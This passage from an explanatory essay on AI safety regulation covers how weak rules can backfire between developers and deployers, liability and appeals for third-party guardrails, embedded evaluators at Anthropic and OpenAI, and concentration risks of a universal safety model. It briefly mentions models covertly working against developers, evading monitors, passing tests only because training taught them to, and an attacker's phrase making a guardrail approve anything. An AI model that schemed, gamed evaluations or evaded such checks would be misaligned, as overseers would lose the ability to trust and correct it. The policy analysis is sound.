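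### A game between developer and deployer

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, treat the problem as a game. According to Fast Company's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, which Laufer wrote, the work has since appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The game has five steps:

1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer's model, for the deployer's finished product, or for both.
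2. The two companies agree how to divide the revenue.
3. The developer decides how much to invest in safety and performance, or drops out.
4. The deployer adds to what it has received, or drops out.
5. The companies sell the product and share the revenue. If either has dropped out, both get nothing.

In the simplest version, safety is the only thing they invest in. The developer brings the model to a safety level *b*₀, and the deployer raises it to *b*₁. Their profits are

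developer: *d* × *r* × *b*₁ − *c*₀ × *b*₀²

deployer: (1 − *d*) × *r* × *b*₁ − *c*₁ × (*b*₁ − *b*₀)²

where *r* is the revenue from each unit of safety, *d* is the developer's share of it, and *c*₀ and *c*₁ set the companies' costs. Because of the squares, each further unit of safety costs more than the last.

Suppose *r*, *c*₀ and *c*₁ are all 1 and the companies split the revenue equally. With no rule, each company adds safety until the cost of adding more would exceed its half of the extra revenue. The developer raises safety to 0.25 and the deployer adds another 0.25, for a total of 0.50. Each company earns 0.5 × 0.50 − 0.25², or 0.1875.

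Now suppose the regulator requires the finished product to reach a safety level of 0.40, below the 0.50 the companies already achieve. The developer knows that the deployer must reach 0.40 whatever the product's safety level when it receives it. If the developer invests nothing, it earns half of 0.40, or 0.20, which is more than before. The deployer does all the work because it still makes a profit of 0.5 × 0.40 − 0.40², or 0.04, and would get nothing by dropping out. The rule has therefore reduced safety to 0.40.

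Without the rule, the developer couldn't have done this. A deployer that received a model with no safety investment would have stopped at 0.25, and the developer would have earned only 0.125.

With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 on the deployer alone lowers safety, and a minimum below 0.375 changes nothing. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak minimum lowers safety whenever both companies get a share of the revenue. They also prove that a minimum at or above the level the companies would have reached anyway cannot lower safety. The table applies their equations to five possible rules.

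| Minimum required | Developer's level | Final safety | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.40 for the deployer | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 1.00 for the deployer | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.50 for the developer | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| 0.50 for the developer and 1.00 for the deployer | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A strict rule for the deployer alone produces a safe product, but the developer contributes just enough to keep the deployer in business and takes all the profit. Only the rule for both companies leaves each of them better off than no rule. Without it, both would like to agree to invest more, but the deployer moves last and would gain by investing less than it had promised. The rule makes that promise believable, which Laufer and colleagues suggest may help explain why companies sometimes ask for regulation.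 But if the minimum for the finished product were above 2 in this example, at least one company would lose money however they divided the revenue, so they would not make the product.

### From the game to real companies

The model is theoretical, and Laufer writes in Fast Company that it doesn't measure the effect of any existing law. It assumes that companies always obey the rule and that customers pay more for a safer product.

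If customers pay little for safety, a rule is less likely to backfire. With revenue of 0.6 per unit instead of 1, the companies in the example would reach a safety level of only 0.30 without a rule, so a minimum of 0.40 would increase safety. The billing firm's patients would bear most of the harm from a leak, so the firm probably wouldn't spend much on safety voluntarily. The same guardrail requirement could easily be a strong rule for that firm and a weak one for a cautious bank.

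The result also depends on how the companies divide the revenue. If they could renegotiate after the regulator announced the 0.40 minimum, and wanted the largest joint profit, they would give the developer just under 40 percent of the revenue. The developer would then gain nothing by shirking, and safety would stay at 0.50. In the paper's own example, which has a minimum of 0.49, the same kind of bargain gives the developer about 88 percent. Safety falls only to 0.49, but the deployer makes no profit. The billing firm probably couldn't negotiate its own terms with a company the size of Anthropic, so a fixed split seems more realistic for it.

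Laufer and colleagues also simulated 49,686 games in which the companies could invest in performance as well as safety. Weak rules aimed mainly at the deployer still backfired. In related tests, when only the deployer had to meet a safety minimum, the developer invested in performance and left safety to the deployer.

### What a required guardrail could displace

Suppose the developer's own safeguards stop 80 percent of the billing agent's dangerous actions, and a new law requires the firm to add LawZero's guardrail, which stops 70 percent. If the two miss actions independently, together they stop 94 percent. But if the developer responds by weakening its safeguards until they stop only 20 percent, the total is 76 percent, which is worse than before the law. The developer's safeguards would have to fall to about 33 percent to cancel the law's benefit. If both checks tend to miss the same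 actions, a smaller cut would cancel it.

A developer would have a commercial reason to cut back its safeguards, because they annoy customers when they block harmless requests. It could relax them only for customers that run an outside guardrail, much as OpenAI already relaxes safeguards for security teams it has verified. But most developers also have customers with no guardrail, and a well-publicized accident would hurt the developer's reputation whoever was legally responsible.

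A regulator could deal with this by testing the developer's model with the outside guardrail disconnected, so the developer gets no credit for a check someone else runs. The deployer would have a separate duty to connect the guardrail, keep it on and choose a safe fallback for blocked actions. The developer would also have to provide a place to connect the guardrail, since the billing firm can't install anything on Anthropic's servers.

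The state laws in California, New York and Illinois apply to developers, so they lack the structure that backfires in the model. Weak rules might still have political side effects. *how valuable are weak ai safety regulations* points out that they could make stronger rules seem more acceptable or persuade people that the problem is already solved, and that the evidence doesn't clearly favour either effect.

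### Who pays when the guardrail is wrong?

LawZero could not reasonably pay for every harm its guardrail missed. In the earlier example, the guardrail prevented half of the billing firm's leaks. The other half would still cost an average of $50,000 a year, more than the $30,000 the firm spent on the guardrail, so LawZero would lose money on a product that did much to protect patients. A more workable rule would make LawZero pay if the guardrail performed worse than its certified error rates or if LawZero had left a known flaw unrepaired. The developer and the deployer would remain responsible for other leaks, since their agent caused them.

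The division of liability would also affect how cautious the guardrail is. Suppose a wrongful block costs the firm $200 and a leak costs $10 million. Blocking an action is worthwhile if the chance of a leak is above about 0.002 percent. But if LawZero's contract made it pay in full for wrongful blocks and capped its liability for a leak at $100,000, LawZero would save money by blocking only when the chance of a leak was above about 0.2 percent. If it paid for leaks but not for wrongful blocks, it would have a reason to block almost everything.

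US law already protects some companies that block things by mistake. A 1996 statute protects companies that provide tools for filtering objectionable material. Under that statute, a federal appeals court ruled in 2009 that the security company Kaspersky was not liable for blocking software from Zango, an advertising company. In 2019, in a dispute between the security companies Enigma and Malwarebytes, the same court held that the statute does not protect blocking a competitor's product for anticompetitive reasons. It is unclear whether the statute would cover a guardrail that stops an agent's payment, because stopping a payment is quite different from filtering material.

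The European Union's revised product liability directive, which applies to products that go on the market after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. The directive covers injuries and damage to private property, among other things, but not a company's lost business. The billing firm would therefore have to rely on its contract with LawZero if a wrongful block cost it money.

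### Appeals

The EU's Digital Services Act lets users appeal a different kind of automated decision. When a social media platform removes a post, it generally has to give a reason and accept complaints for at least six months, and it can't use software alone to decide those complaints. The user can also go to a certified outside body, which normally has 90 days to decide.

The billing firm's employees can't wait 90 days for their wages, so a guardrail would also need a faster procedure. A manager who doesn't run the agent could review the blocked payroll within minutes, release it and sign a record of the decision. If the payment turned out to be a theft, the firm would be responsible. An independent body could later decide whether the guardrail had been wrong and tell LawZero to correct it.

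Such an override weakens the guardrail's authority, because a firm that can release any blocked action can ignore the guardrail. A law could prohibit overrides for the most dangerous actions or require approval from someone outside the firm. It could also require firms to report their overrides to the regulator. Frequent overrides at one firm might indicate a careless manager, while the same pattern across many firms would suggest that the guardrail had too many false positives.

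### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Somebody other than LawZero should measure how often Scientist AI is wrong. The closest existing precedent is a set of agreements that let outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Those agreements mostly cover the companies' own models, so the comparison is only partial.

According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests the most capable models, now has access similar to that of Anthropic's employees. Anthropic says it can't publish all safety-relevant information because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. The evaluators can examine that information and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has company equipment and workspace. Boero (2026) notes in *Six évaluateurs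 indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto the team's reports, but it can require some redactions.

Those redactions can remove a lot. METR reported in its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers move faster. Readers could learn METR's conclusion but not check most of the reasoning behind it.

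In September, OpenAI's Sam Altman also promised employee-like access, but the program OpenAI announced on November 16 is narrower. It involves METR, Apollo Research (which studies whether models deceive their developers), Transluce (a nonprofit research lab), and Goodfire (a company that analyzes models' internal workings).

| Evaluator | What it examines | Limits on what it publishes |
|---|---|---|
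| METR at Anthropic | The risks of Anthropic's models | Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would detect it | OpenAI can request redactions; what employees say needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
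| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Critics think this falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the organizations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. That would discourage employees from reporting problems quietly. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees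 and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the pilot's terms. Transluce staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, and OpenAI must approve each of them. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs. The full report will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear complaints about access. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. A regulator could require the same list from anyone who tests a safety model, since it takes little work to produce and readers can use it to see where testing was limited.

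Apollo Research has a similar right to describe the limits on its work. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) says six Apollo staff will work at OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that bar OpenAI from demanding a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz thinks the evaluators are good choices but that Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An evaluator that might sell itself to the company it evaluates has a conflict of interest.

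One part of the program comes close to checking a safety model. METR has already tested how well OpenAI's monitors withstand attempts to get past them, and OpenAI has preliminarily agreed to another such test. Scientist AI would need similar tests, but the evaluators would need more than LawZero's permission. To find out whether the guardrail was right to block a command at the billing firm, they might have to look at patient records, which would require the firm's permission too.

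Publication rules would also have to treat a guardrail's error rates differently from its specific flaws. Deployers need the error rates to decide how far to trust the guardrail, but a detailed description of a flaw could help attackers until LawZero fixed it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. Such a delay is sensible for a guardrail, provided it has a deadline so that the company can't postpone bad news indefinitely.

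Evaluators with better access would still need reliable ways to test AI systems. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of verifying and auditing is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI might try to escape human control. A model may do well on a test simply because its training taught it to pass such tests. The lack of methods Cotra describes makes it harder to test whether a guardrail would notice a new kind of deception by a highly capable agent than to check whether it blocked a known theft.

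The findings also need consequences. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations may achieve little if their results have little influence on a company's decisions. The current agreements are voluntary, so a company could decline to renew one after a critical report. A law could give evaluators a right of access and let the regulator suspend a safety model's certificate.

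Certifiers can make mistakes too. The German company TÜV Rheinland certified the quality controls of PIP, a French manufacturer that was secretly filling breast implants with industrial silicone. Women who had received the implants sued the certifier, and French and German courts disagreed about whether it was liable. A law on safety models would do better to specify in advance whether the company providing the model is liable for its mistakes.

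### When every deployer uses the same guardrail

A mistake in widely used security software can disrupt many organizations at once. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 78 minutes, but many of the computers had to be repaired by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights, estimated its losses at $500 million and sued CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike replied that its contract limited its liability to a much smaller sum.

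A universal safety model could fail in the same way. If a bad update made it block every payment, companies across a country might miss payroll on the same day. A failure to block something dangerous would be less visible. An attacker who found a phrase that made the model approve anything could use it against every deployer until someone noticed.

Using several safety models would reduce this risk, but not the average amount of harm. Suppose 1,000 deployers all use one model, which has a 2 percent chance each year of a serious flaw. An average of 20 deployers are exposed per year, but in most years none are, and occasionally all 1,000 are. If the deployers divide themselves equally among five models with the same flaw rate, the average is still 20. If the flaws are independent, the chance that all five models have one in the same year is about one in 300 million. But the chance that at least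 one model does rises to almost 10 percent, which helps an attacker who is willing to target any deployer.

The five organizations' guardrails might well share flaws. If the organizations all fine-tuned them from the same open-weight model, one trick could work on every guardrail. A regulator that wanted real variety would have to look at how each organization built its guardrail, not just count the organizations.

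LawZero could also send each update to a small share of its customers first, as CrowdStrike said it would do after the 2024 failure. If 1 percent of customers received an update a day early and it blocked every payment, they would probably notice before the other 99 percent installed it. But when an update repairs a flaw that attackers are already using, the same delay leaves most customers exposed for another day.

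### Control of a universal safety model

If every agent in a country had to obey one safety model, its owner would have a lot of power. Scientist AI can only block actions, not order them, but whoever chose the list of harms and the threshold, α, could still stop agents from paying a political party or buying from a competitor. If the agents' commands also went to the owner's servers, the owner could see what companies throughout the country were doing. Bengio wants a predictor with no goals of its own, which would reduce the danger from the AI but would not restrain the people in charge of it.

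In a 2023 essay for the *Journal of Democracy*, Bengio proposed that a network of independent laboratories in several democracies, rather than a single laboratory, develop defences against dangerous AI. A government could apply the same idea to guardrails by certifying several and letting each deployer choose. No single owner could then stop every agent, and a deployer that suspected favouritism could switch. But deployers would also be tempted to switch to the most lenient model, so the government would have to set a strict minimum standard for certification.

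Web browsers have relied on many certified checkers for decades, accepting a website as genuine if any one of these certificate authorities vouches for it. In 2011, a hacker broke into one of them, the Dutch company DigiNotar, and issued false certificates for Google and other sites. Someone used them to spy on about 300,000 people, mostly in Iran. Browser makers stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates, and the company soon went bankrupt, but the web kept working because most sites used other authorities. Having several safety models should work better for guardrails than having several authorities did for the web, because one bad authority endangered users of every site, while a weak safety model would mainly endanger its own customers and the people their agents affected.

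Public ownership alone is less convincing. It would prevent a private company from using the safety model for profit, but critics of the US government's conduct in June 2026 would be unlikely to want that government to control every agent's guardrail. Dividing the work would be safer. A legislature could define the harms, several organizations could run the safety models, an independent agency could test them, and courts could hear appeals. This would be slower and more expensive than a single safety model, and the bodies would have to be independent in practice.

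The case for universal safety models is strongest when the list of harms is short and public. A rule against helping to make biological weapons gives the model's owner little room for abuse, whereas a rule against "harmful payments" could cover almost anything. Testers could look for favouritism by submitting thousands of pairs of commands that differ in only one detail, such as which party receives a donation. They would probably detect a broad bias but could easily miss a hidden instruction to block payments to one journalist.
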